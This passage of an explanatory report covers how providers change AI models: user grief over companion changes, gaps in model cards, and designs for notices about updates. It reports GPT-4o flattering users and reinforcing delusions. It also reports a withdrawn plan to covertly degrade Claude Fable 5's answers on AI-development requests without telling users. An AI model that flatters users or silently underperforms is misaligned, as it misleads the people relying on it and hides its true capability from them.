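*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of how providers handle such changes. It covers 30 cases in which a provider altered, restricted or ended an AI companion. For 19 of them, it analyses 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, using unrelated forums to account for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% after a change, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by about 6%.

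Advance notice has some experimental support. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, and the warning helped strongly attached people most. In Do and colleagues' own data, poor communication made no detectable difference on the day of the change. After that, the odds of showing signs of depression grew about 1.4% a day faster when communication was poor, which would compound to 21% higher odds after two weeks, but the margin of error includes no effect.

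When announcing a new model, a developer has to tell users what they will lose. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 before its release, yet one person in Lai's study complained of losing GPT-4o "without prior notice". OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o in February 2026, and posting under #keep4o peaked around the retirement date. The peak doesn't prove the notice failed, because the notice also gave people time to organise, and the number of posts is a poor measure of distress.

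Notice can also give people time to act. The companion app Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead. The researcher Jaime Banks questioned 58 of its users around that time, and many of them tried to recreate their companion on another service.

**Keeping both versions available for a period** has indirect support. Do and colleagues counted continued access to an old model as practical help, along with exported conversations, refunds, farewell interactions and mental health resources. Without such help, the odds of lonely language rose by 49% more at the start (margin of error 7% to 108%). The gap then shrank by about 3.8% a day, so on the central estimates it would close in about ten days (0.400 ÷ 0.038). Only 8 of the 30 cases included any help, and the study can't separate the effect of continued access from that of a refund.

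A period when both versions are available suits someone who uses the model for work, because she can try both on her own tasks before she has to switch. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models available during transitions. But after GPT-4o returned, paying users had both models for about six months, and the protest still peaked at the end. Perhaps those who remained were the most attached, or perhaps they had learned from the return that protest works.

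**Letting users return to the old behaviour** has been tested most directly. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested. Half also read that they could return to the original. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
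|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When users had no option to return to the old behaviour, the update that made the model colder raised mourning by 42 points. Giving them that option removed about 12 of those points. When nothing had changed, the same option nearly doubled mourning, possibly because it made people suspect a hidden change. Providers should therefore offer it only when the model's manner has changed.

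These were reactions to an imagined update. Luka did restore the original companions on 24 March 2023 for people who had joined before February, but the posts the researchers collected end in February, so they can't show whether this eased anyone's grief. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of posts from five Reddit forums, gives a reason for caution, because it found that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix their companion.

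Many users try to restore the old behaviour themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), based on interviews, a survey and Reddit discussions, describes people who write standing instructions to keep a companion stable through updates. Even the API may not offer the version they miss. Wu notes that OpenAI has published no fixed snapshot of the later GPT-4o that people knew from ChatGPT. The most recent GPT-4o snapshot dates from November 2024.

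Many protesters asked for **the reason for the change**, but none of these studies tests whether giving one reduces distress. Replika's users didn't know why their companions had changed or how long the change would last, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people's responses depended partly on whom or what they held responsible. An honest reason could still hurt, since an attached user may hear "We made the model less flattering" as a judgement on the relationship.

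**A farewell message** has not been tested either. One person in Lai's study wished for "a chance to say goodbye" to a companion called Hugh. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed several endings, including a companion whose lifespan is set from the start, but did not try them on users. They found more closure among people who ended the relationship themselves, but a farewell scheduled by a company may not have the same effect, because the user has not chosen to leave. Tone matters too. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy as part of the demonstration, and Wu lists this among the things that contributed to the dispute.

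### Whether to preserve the old manner

Lai argues that companies that cultivate a companion-like personality take on duties when they end it. Users put months of conversation into something that only the company controls, and many can't take it elsewhere. On this view, even a company with good reasons for a change may owe its users notice, time and some way to keep what they can. Adults can also reasonably object when a company decides which kind of conversation is good for them.

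The opposing argument is that the old manner was harmful. When Kirgis and colleagues ran their simulated delusional conversations in the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o produced three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, a user's wish to keep the model is weak evidence that keeping it is good for her. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements.

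Evidence that companions harm ordinary users is less clear. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research in which Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. But the users interviewed often said they were already lonely or grieving when they turned to a companion, so some of the difference may have existed before they started using one. Kirgis and colleagues' simulated users were also very atypical, and GPT-5 still flattered them and rarely pushed back.

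People quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments, missed the model's warmth and understanding. None of them asked for a model that would agree with a bad plan, although users may find it hard to tell understanding from agreement. If a provider can separate warmth from flattery, it could restore a friendly tone without restoring the habit of endorsing delusions.

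The two sides also conflict over fewer remedies than it first appears. Giving notice, letting users export their conversations and offering a farewell don't keep a harmful manner in use longer than planned. Running the old and new models side by side for a time, or letting users switch back, does prolong it, and the most attached users are the most likely to choose the old model. If that model reinforces delusions, this is a strong reason to keep the overlap short and to offer help with leaving. Poonsiriwong and colleagues similarly consider some endings essential and want them to direct people towards human relationships.

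Attachment also takes time to form. OpenAI reversed the flattering update of April 2025 after only a few days, but when it withdrew GPT-4o that August, some users had been talking to the model for more than a year.

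## What model cards record about change

Release notes are usually short, and providers publish most of their test results in the model card or system card that accompanies a new model. A lawyer who wonders whether an update has made her chatbot worse at contracts might look there for a comparison of the two versions on work like hers. But a card mainly describes the new version alone. When providers do compare it with the old one, the comparisons that researchers have counted are about safety.

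### From two pages to two hundred

Model cards began as short documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages with each trained model, covering what it is for, how they tested it and how well it did. It also proposed that they report results for separate groups of people as well as overall, because commercial face-recognition systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women and this was discovered only after release.

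The proposed card describes one model at one time, except for one line in the first of its nine sections. There, under "model version", developers should explain how the model differs from previous versions, so that readers can match known bugs to versions and compare models.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would have many kinds of reader, including AI developers, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected.

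System cards are much longer. According to Abraham and Bucknall, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has forty pages and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than two hundred. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed the documents for five leading models in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They found sections on biological risks, cyberattacks and deception in the GPT-5 card, and sections on interpretability research and the model's own welfare in the Claude 4.5 card. Regulators and safety researchers can use this material, but it would rarely help someone decide whether to check a contract summary.

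Some system cards describe how a model differs from an earlier one. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the changes in refusal rates and safety scores since Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's card for Llama 4 compares its safety results with those of Llama 3.3. These comparisons come with major releases, and Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely revise their documentation after later changes to a model's training or safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) calls for "living" system cards that record updates and fixed hazards across releases, much as software changelogs do.

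Even people who want better model cards can treat change as a minor topic. Mamirov and colleagues built a 100-point scoring scheme for documentation that gives one point for a model's "version progression" and two for its token count.

### How complete the cards are

Most research on how complete model cards are uses Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% on evaluation. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

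In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. But they found that safety sections often contain only general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", without any tests or observed failures. Readers can't learn anything about an update from such a disclaimer.

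*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examines standardised inventories that software generates from Hugging Face records. Descriptions of technical limitations appeared in 16.74% of the inventories and safety-risk assessments in 9.76%. Some of the gaps may exist because the software failed to find the information.

Cards are also hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they studied, and information about usage appeared under 97 of those names. Chae and colleagues found that cards from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so two versions from one company should be easier to compare than two rival products.

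Comparing versions also requires the old version's results, which developers don't always keep. *Zeno* (2023) reports interviews with 18 people who build AI systems, all of whom update their models. Their teams often ran tests inconsistently and with different tools, so records of past performance were scattered or lost, which made new failures hard to find.

### Whether non-experts can use a card

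In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied a card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. They first interviewed ten experts, all of whom doubted that a non-expert would understand the standard card or know how to act on it. The researchers then built an interactive card that lets readers type in their own sentences, upload data and see how accurate the model is for groups they define.

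Crisan and colleagues tried their interactive model card on 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no formal training in the field. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand than the standard card, and fifteen said they would use it in their daily work. Four felt that it gave them too much information. These opinions are weak evidence of understanding, especially since everyone saw the standard card first and then got a demonstration of the new one. The researchers chose not to let readers compare models, because they saw a card as a description of a single model, but comparison is the feature that an interactive card for an update would need most.

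A shorter document may help as much as an interactive one. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) had 235 people do a task using either a brief card about an AI system's risks and benefits or a full report. Developers rated the card's usability at 67 and the report's at 59, and compliance experts rated them 69 and 58. The 105 ordinary people preferred the card even more strongly. People who used the card also produced better work, which is stronger evidence for the card than their preference.

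### A scorecard for disclosing updates

Abraham and Bucknall tested whether providers keep their documents up to date with their models. They scored nine providers on 29 questions, such as whether a provider repeats its safety tests after an update. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. Meta scored lowest with 8 and OpenAI highest with 23.

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
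| Publishes release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety figures, such as refusal rates | 7 of 9 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Names the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Lets an outsider tie the model it serves to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

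The fourth row gives two numbers because the paper does: its text has "four of nine", followed by a score of 3/9.

Six providers compare the safety of their versions, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in their notes. A company that publishes a thorough model card for each launch can therefore still leave changes between major releases unexplained.

The GPT-5 card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines. Developers can request a dated snapshot, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but the card doesn't identify which snapshot OpenAI tested. A reader who compares this card with a later one therefore can't be sure which versions she is comparing.

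Anthropic comes closest to solving this problem. Its Opus 4.7 card states that the company evaluated the final released snapshot. However, some figures for dangerous abilities are the highest result from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. These figures are a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but they don't describe the model customers use.

Outsiders must take the provider's word that the model it serves is the one it tested. Replicate, a company that runs models for other developers, offers an alternative by labeling each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a researcher can later confirm that the same version is running.

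One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not rescore the providers, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. The zeros in the table are probably the most reliable results, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting them. The count of providers that document behaviour changes required more judgement and also has the discrepancy. The scores measure only public disclosure, so a low-scoring provider may still keep good internal records.

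### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers more companies and a wider range of topics. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to whistleblower protection. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

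The decline may overstate how much more secretive companies became in a year, because Wan and colleagues made the index stricter and kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same. But some of the decline is probably real. A few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, and the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), shows that the share of companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

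Only two of the indicators deal directly with updates: whether the company discloses a versioning protocol and a changelog. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition, awarded the changelog point if a technical audience could understand the changelog. A company could therefore do well on the index without telling ordinary users anything useful about an update. The reverse is also possible, since OpenAI came first on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard but ranked in the bottom two of the six companies that the index has covered every year.

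Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers of leading models rarely report results on shared benchmarks for responsible AI. This limits comparisons between companies more than comparisons between versions of a model, because a company can show what changed in an update by running its own test on both versions.

### Intended behaviour and measured behaviour

Providers also publish documents about how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026. Readers can compare an old edition with a new one to learn what the company now intends. The transparency index gives credit for disclosing these intentions, with separate indicators for permitted behaviour and desired response style.

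A revised document has no effect on a model until the provider trains the model differently or changes its instructions, and the result may still differ from the plan. For example, readers couldn't tell from OpenAI's revised rules of August 2026 how often ChatGPT now swore, or whether the revision had caused the swearing. A model's behavior can also change when the company's intentions haven't, as when GPT-4o began to flatter people.

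Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how far updates reach beyond their purpose. Before retraining a model, they declared which questions the update should affect, such as medical ones. Afterwards they counted the answers that had changed elsewhere, which they call leakage:

leakage = changed answers outside the declared area ÷ all questions outside that area

When they retrained models for one subject or one policy, only about 7–36% of the changed answers fell inside the declared area. One medical update to a Qwen model changed 9.9% of its answers to non-medical questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points, which sounds like a harmless bonus. But 7.7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. If g is the share that became right and l the share that became wrong, then

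g + l = 7.7 and g − l = 1.1, so g = 4.4 and l = 3.3

The update introduced new errors on about one in 30 non-medical questions. A notice that the update concerned medicine would have correctly described the developer's intention but misled anyone who used the model for law.

These were mostly multiple-choice questions, and the largest model was probably smaller than the leading commercial ones. Usama and Qadir also reduced leakage by training the new version to repeat the old one's answers to a broad set of other prompts. A few hundred to a few thousand questions were then often enough to certify that leakage was below 5%. The method doesn't yet work for open-ended chat, where processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of responses even without an update.

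A revised behaviour document is still useful as a list of things to test. If OpenAI relaxes its default on swearing, it can measure how often the old and new snapshots swear unprompted and publish both rates.

### A change section for a card

A card could report such measurements in a separate section on what has changed. The table shows five parts the section would need, with an example for employment law. The figures and dates in the example are invented.

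| Part | What the provider reports | Invented example: employment law |
|---|---|---|
| Versions compared | The exact snapshots, and whether the test included the chatbot's system prompt and filters | Snapshot of 3 March against snapshot of 9 June, both inside the chatbot at default settings |
| Better or worse | Each version's success rate, and a margin of error for the difference | 95% before and 80% after, on 1,000 questions: a fall of 15 points (margin 12.5 to 17.5) |
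| New errors | How many there are, and on what kind of question | 170 new errors, 140 of them about dismissal; 20 old errors corrected |
| Refusals | How often each version declined | 6 questions before and 9 after: no clear change |
| Not tested | Known gaps | Uploaded contracts, long conversations, languages other than English |

The first part matters because API tests can miss changes to the system around the model, such as the 100-word limit in Claude Code.

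The margin of error in the second part comes from the questions on which the two versions differ. With 170 new errors and 20 corrections among 1,000 questions, it is

1.96 × √(170 + 20 − 150²/1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

The owner of a small firm can use the third part to decide what to do. Suppose 400 of the questions were about dismissal, and the old version got 95% of them right, the same as for the rest. The new version corrected 10 of the old version's errors but made 140 new ones, so accuracy on dismissal fell to 62.5%. On the other 600 questions it fell only to about 92%. An owner who saw only the overall figure might start checking every answer. With the breakdown, she can take questions about dismissal elsewhere and change little else.

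Such a section would take a lot of testing to produce well. The provider should ask each question several times, as Cacioli did, to separate real changes from luck. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the margin would grow to about 8 points. If a provider tested 50 kinds of task, two or three would, by chance, appear to have changed even if none had (50 × 0.05 = 2.5). The provider should therefore list every task it tested and repeat the test for any that seem to have changed.

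The provider would also choose the tasks and could leave out embarrassing ones. Outsiders may not be free to check, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that prohibit or may discourage independent benchmarking. The list of untested areas would help a little. For GPT-4o in April 2025, it could have included flattery, but a provider can list only the gaps it has thought of.

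### Who could bring the content to users

Few people would read this section, judging by how few read release notes. One expert in Crisan and colleagues' study pointed out that some people open documentation only when they run into a problem. The section could still be useful, because one reader can act on behalf of thousands of users.

Companies that build products on a model have the strongest reason to read the change section of its model card. *Zeno* describes a team whose product relied on Google's speech-to-text service to detect filler words such as "um". After an update, the service stopped detecting them, and the team had to switch to Amazon. A change section could have warned the team in advance, and its customers would not have needed to read anything.

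Some evidence suggests that developers pay attention to model cards. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with downloads of similar models. This suggests that a card can influence which model developers choose, but not that they understood the card. The three highest scorers in the transparency index sell mainly to businesses, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation.

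IT departments could use the section when they choose settings for a whole hospital or law firm. A professional association could turn the line about dismissal into a one-sentence bulletin for employment lawyers. Some people already look for reviews of an update, and reviewers could inform them better with the card's figures.

Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers also publish their documentation in a machine-readable format, and two of the nine providers in the scorecard already do this for their changelogs. A program that drafts employment letters could then find the drop in accuracy in the documentation and send questions about dismissal to the old snapshot, if the provider still offered it.

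None of this is certain to help the owner of a small firm. Only the provider is sure to be able to reach her, and a notice such as "less reliable on dismissal since 9 June" is short enough to show inside the chatbot.

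## How a notice inside the product can work

The owner of a small firm may never open a model card, but she sees the chatbot's screen every time she asks it a question, so a notice there can reach her. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers into 18 guidelines for products that use AI. The last is "Notify users about changes".

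Microsoft's *Guideline 18* explains that users need to adjust their expectations after a major model update. Its example is a fitness tracker that used to count steps badly on hills and stairs. Users who learn that it has improved can start relying on it there. The guideline adds that an update can make a system worse in some domains while improving it overall, and advises developers to check for new errors. It gives no example of how to tell users that something has got worse.

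### The evidence behind the guideline

Amershi and colleagues asked 49 design practitioners to check 20 popular products against the guidelines. The practitioners found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. This shows that the guidelines apply to real products, but it doesn't show that following them helps users.

*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the effect on users. Participants read about two fictional email programs that sorted messages by importance. One notified users when an update changed how the sorting worked, and the other did not. Sixty-one participants (90%) preferred the program with notifications, and most of them said they wanted to stay informed.

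The notification had small effects on people's ratings, accounting for about 4% of the variation in how secure they felt, 3% in how in control they felt and 2% in their trust. Half of the participants read that the programs worked well most of the time, and half that they only sometimes did. Li and colleagues report no sign that this difference changed the notification's effect. The notification apparently reassured people whether or not the product deserved it, so the study shows that users like notices, but not that notices help them trust a product only as much as it deserves. Participants only read about the programs and didn't use them, and Li and colleagues note that the benefit may depend on users paying attention.

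In a survey about explanations, people trusted a product more when they read that it offered an explanation, even though they never saw one. A "See what changed" link could likewise reassure users who never click it, which gives designers another reason for care.

### Showing the old and new versions side by side

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested whether people could judge an update correctly. Their 280 participants trained an AI agent to play a simple game on a grid. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants learned these rules, passed a quiz and played three practice games themselves.

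In each of the five rounds that followed, a participant watched the agent play and corrected moves she disagreed with. The software then picked a new version from a set of ready-made agents based on which best matched her corrections. The new version was not always a better player. What she saw next depended on her group.

| Group | What people saw after each update | People |
|---|---|---|
| Text notice | A message that the agent had changed | 69 |
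| Familiar board | Both versions on the board where they had just made corrections | 62 |
| Random board | Both versions on a board drawn at random from 18 | 76 |
| Contrast board | Both versions on a board where their scores differed most | 73 |

The three groups that saw paired demonstrations could accept or reject the update. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the version they chose scored better on average across all 18 boards.

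People who saw the contrast board chose correctly most often. Their advantage over people who saw the familiar board came mainly from updates that made the agent worse overall. After those updates, the contrast group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the familiar-board group. When an update helped, the two groups did almost equally well.

A score of 42% is worse than guessing, and the familiar board may be part of the reason. In the text-notice group, where the software adopted every update, 74% of updates improved play on the familiar board but only 65% improved it across all boards. Some updates looked good on the board people were watching but were bad elsewhere. The familiar-board group was better at judging that one board. When updates helped, it was right about the board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the contrast group.

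If 35 of every 100 updates fail to help, a user who accepts every update gets all 35. At the measured rates, people who see the familiar board would accept about 20 of them (35 × 0.58), and people who see the contrast board would accept about 10 (35 × 0.273).

After the fifth round, participants chose whether they or the agent would play for a cash bonus. The contrast group had trained better agents, with an average score of 9.77, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the text-notice group. Its members also let the agent play most often, though the difference was statistically clear only against the random-board group. In the contrast group alone, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who played themselves, as they should if reliance is calibrated to the agent's skill.

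People rated their satisfaction with the explanation at 4.90 out of 7 for the contrast board, 4.98 for the familiar board and 4.61 for the random one, but these differences could be due to chance. The familiar board did better on one question, about whether the demonstration helped people see how their feedback had changed the agent. A provider that chose between such notices by asking users which they liked could easily pick the less informative one.

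The experiment doesn't show that a paired demonstration beats a good written notice. People in the text-notice group read only that the agent had changed, and they had no choice to make, so nobody knows how well they would have judged. The researchers also told people that updates could make the agent worse, which a typical release note doesn't do. Their main tests treated several judgements from each person as independent, so the results are somewhat less certain than they look, though the 31-point gap on bad updates is still large.

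### Choosing examples for a chatbot

Anyone who knew the rules of the grid game could see which version had played better, but a chatbot user who sees two fluent answers about dismissal from a job may not know which is right. A paired demonstration for a chatbot therefore has to point out the mistake, with a line such as "The new answer leaves out the notice period."

A chatbot update also improves some answers and worsens others, so a single example can mislead. In the invented employment-law test for a model card, the new version made 170 new errors, corrected 20 old ones and left 810 results unchanged. A provider could truthfully show one correction and leave readers thinking the model had improved. Showing one correction and one new error would suggest that the two were equally common, although new errors outnumbered corrections by more than eight to one. A notice that uses examples therefore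 needs to include the counts.

The provider can reduce the temptation to choose flattering examples by setting a rule for selecting them before it sees any answers from the new version. To make the examples revealing, it could find the kind of task with the largest net change, in this case dismissal, and then draw at random from the questions of that kind whose answers changed.

Outsiders who know the counts can also check for cherry-picking. If a provider drew three examples at random from all 190 changed questions, the chance that all three were corrections would be

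(20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (190 × 189 × 188) ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. Three flattering examples from such a test would almost certainly mean that someone had chosen them.

A provider could also rerun a user's own earlier questions on both versions of the model, much like showing people the familiar board in the game. The familiar board gave people a poor picture of the agent as a whole, but familiar examples might still work well for someone who asks a chatbot mostly about dismissal, since that is the topic she cares about most. Solomon and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of demonstration.

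### Who sees the notice, and when

A warning about dismissal is useful to people who ask about it. The provider could find them by searching past conversations, but some users would object. In Li and colleagues' surveys, participants raised privacy concerns about several features that relied on tracking their activity. Checking only the current question avoids building a profile of the user, but the check has to be accurate.

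Suppose 100 of every 10,000 questions concern dismissal, and a filter recognises 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The notice would appear for 90 relevant questions and 198 irrelevant ones (0.02 × 9,900), so about two in three notices would be irrelevant. If the provider cut the false alarm rate to 0.2%, there would be about 20 false alarms, and roughly four in five notices would be relevant. For rare tasks, false alarms affect how useful the notice is more than missed questions do.

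The best time to show a notice depends on whether the model got worse or better. A warning about a decline should appear beside the affected question, where the owner can act on it at once. People would often miss news of an improvement there. The nurse who gave up on Fable 5, for example, no longer asks it clinical questions, so she wouldn't see the notice. An email might reach her, and a message at her next visit would work if she still used the chatbot for something else.

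A notice that appears when someone first uses the product after an update suits changes that affect a whole conversation. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing ChatGPT conversations continued on newer models, according to OpenAI's release notes. A user who reopened a month-old chat would see her old messages but get replies from a different model. A line at that point in the chat could tell her that the model had changed.

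Microsoft also advises designers to match the size and speed of an update to what users expect, and to release it gradually where that helps. With a gradual release, a date that is right for one account may be wrong for another, as it was for some Mistral users in September 2026. The notice should therefore give the date each user's own chatbot changed.

### How prominent to make it

One practitioner in Amershi and colleagues' study praised a navigation app for announcing important new features in small callouts and using pop-ups only for those that needed the user's explicit attention. Providers could divide AI updates in the same way. A change in tone needs at most a small label, while a large rise in errors about dismissing employees could justify interrupting a user who is about to dismiss someone.

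Microsoft illustrates its own guideline with a 2019 *Office What's New* dialog that lists changes to AI features along with other new features. This is convenient for curious users, but people tend to stop reading notices they see routinely, so a decline in the model's performance should be announced separately.

When Li and colleagues described a program that automatically paused notifications while the user was busy, some participants felt more in control and others felt less. A setting that lets users choose between immediate notices and a periodic summary would suit both groups, as long as notices of serious declines still appear at the affected task.

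### When another model answers

A provider also has to decide what to show when a router or filter passes a single request to another model. In August 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes for GPT-5. The Decoder reported that users could also see which model had written an answer by holding the cursor over the Regenerate button.

The next month, OpenAI began testing a router that moved messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that the switch was obvious only to users who asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one user who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model picker "UI theater".

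Telling users about a model switch only when they ask helps only those who already suspect one, and participants in Mohanty and colleagues' face-matching study couldn't tell when a switch had happened.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it promised to tell users every time its filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry passed a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8. But Fable 5's 319-page system card also described a safeguard for requests about developing advanced AI models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would deliberately limit its effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

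AI researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. An invisible one can be narrower, so Anthropic could launch sooner and flag very few harmless requests by mistake. The company said this had been "the wrong tradeoff". *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept the restriction, but that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8.

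The hidden version would have been especially bad for calibration. A researcher whose harmless request triggered it would have received a weak answer under Fable 5's name. She might have concluded that her idea was poor, or that Fable 5 was bad at her whole subject. Either way, she would have had no reason to report a mistake.

Anthropic's current design shows users a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and it also gives them some control over switching. After a switch, the model picker stays on the weaker model until they change it back. If they turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to another model. Anthropic also explains that a file or web page can trigger a switch, which helps users understand switches that their own words didn't cause. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation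 with Opus 5* shows that by autumn 2026 the company used the same notices and labels for two more models.

Developers who build on Fable 5 can set up a similar fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response the developer receives names the model that answered. The app's users will know which model answered only if the developer shows them.

These notices cover single requests, so users don't learn from them that the filter itself has changed. Anthropic's help page gives 6 August 2026 as the date of the new biology filter, but the nurse would have to visit that page to see it. A label also has limited value to someone who doesn't know how the two models differ. The nurse can't tell from "Opus 5 answered" whether to check a drug dose more carefully.

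### Keeping an older version within reach

Sometimes a user's best response to a notice is to go back to the old version. In the worked example based on Bansal and colleagues' game, going back would have recovered the 60 cents that no notice could. Access to the old version can also help users who grieve for a model's old manner.

ChatGPT lets only some users choose an older model, and only for a time. Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* reported that GPT-4o returned in August 2025 for paying users. In May 2026 OpenAI gave paying users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for its o3 model. In workplaces and universities, an administrator can switch on whichever older models are still available, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. An employee there may therefore be unable to act on even a good notice.

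Switching entirely to the old version would also deprive the owner of the small firm of any improvements in other subjects, even though the answers about dismissal would be better. A button that sent one question to the old version would avoid this. It is technically feasible, since Anthropic's fallback already reruns a single request on another model within the same conversation. The provider would have to keep the old version running, and shouldn't offer it for tasks where it is unsafe.

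### A vague notice rewritten

OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and one to GPT-5.5 Instant in May. Both notes promised better "response style and quality". A provider could use the same words for the invented update that made a chatbot worse at employment law:

> We've updated the assistant to improve response style and quality.

A specific notice, also invented, could appear below an answer about dismissal:

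> Since 9 June, this assistant has made more mistakes about dismissing staff. In our tests, it got 250 of 400 dismissal questions right, down from 380. On other employment questions, it got 92% right, down from 95%. We recommend the previous version for questions about dismissal. It is available until 9 September.

One button would send the user's question to the previous version. Another would show a test question with both versions' answers and mark the mistake. The table lists the finding behind each change.

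| Change to the notice | Supporting finding | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a decline, not just an "update" | A bare update message raised trust by about 0.7 points out of 7 (Pareek and colleagues) | A simulated AI update that improved accuracy |
| Offers a paired demonstration | People who saw a revealing example rejected more bad updates (Solomon and colleagues) | AI updates in a grid game |
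| Separates dismissal from other employment questions | After a warning about antidepressants, young people also made fewer visits to doctors for depression | Drug warnings |
| Gives numbers | Patients greatly overestimated side effects described only as "common" or "rare" | Medicine leaflets |
| Recommends one action | Advice to monitor patients had little lasting effect, while doctors dropped a drug faster if they had an alternative (Dusetzina) | Drug warnings |
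| Appears with the affected question | Alerts in doctors' software improved prescribing in 8 of 13 randomised trials | Medical software |

Only the first two rows draw on experiments with AI updates, and neither experiment used a chatbot. The other four are reasonable inferences from medicine, though the last two are based on how doctors behave rather than how ordinary readers do.

The notice's four sentences are a lot to read below an answer, and the figures may distract a hurried owner from the button. The provider could show the full text once and afterwards only a short line, "Less reliable on dismissal since 9 June", with the button beside it. This could also help keep owners from getting used to the notice and ignoring it.

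## What the law requires providers to tell users

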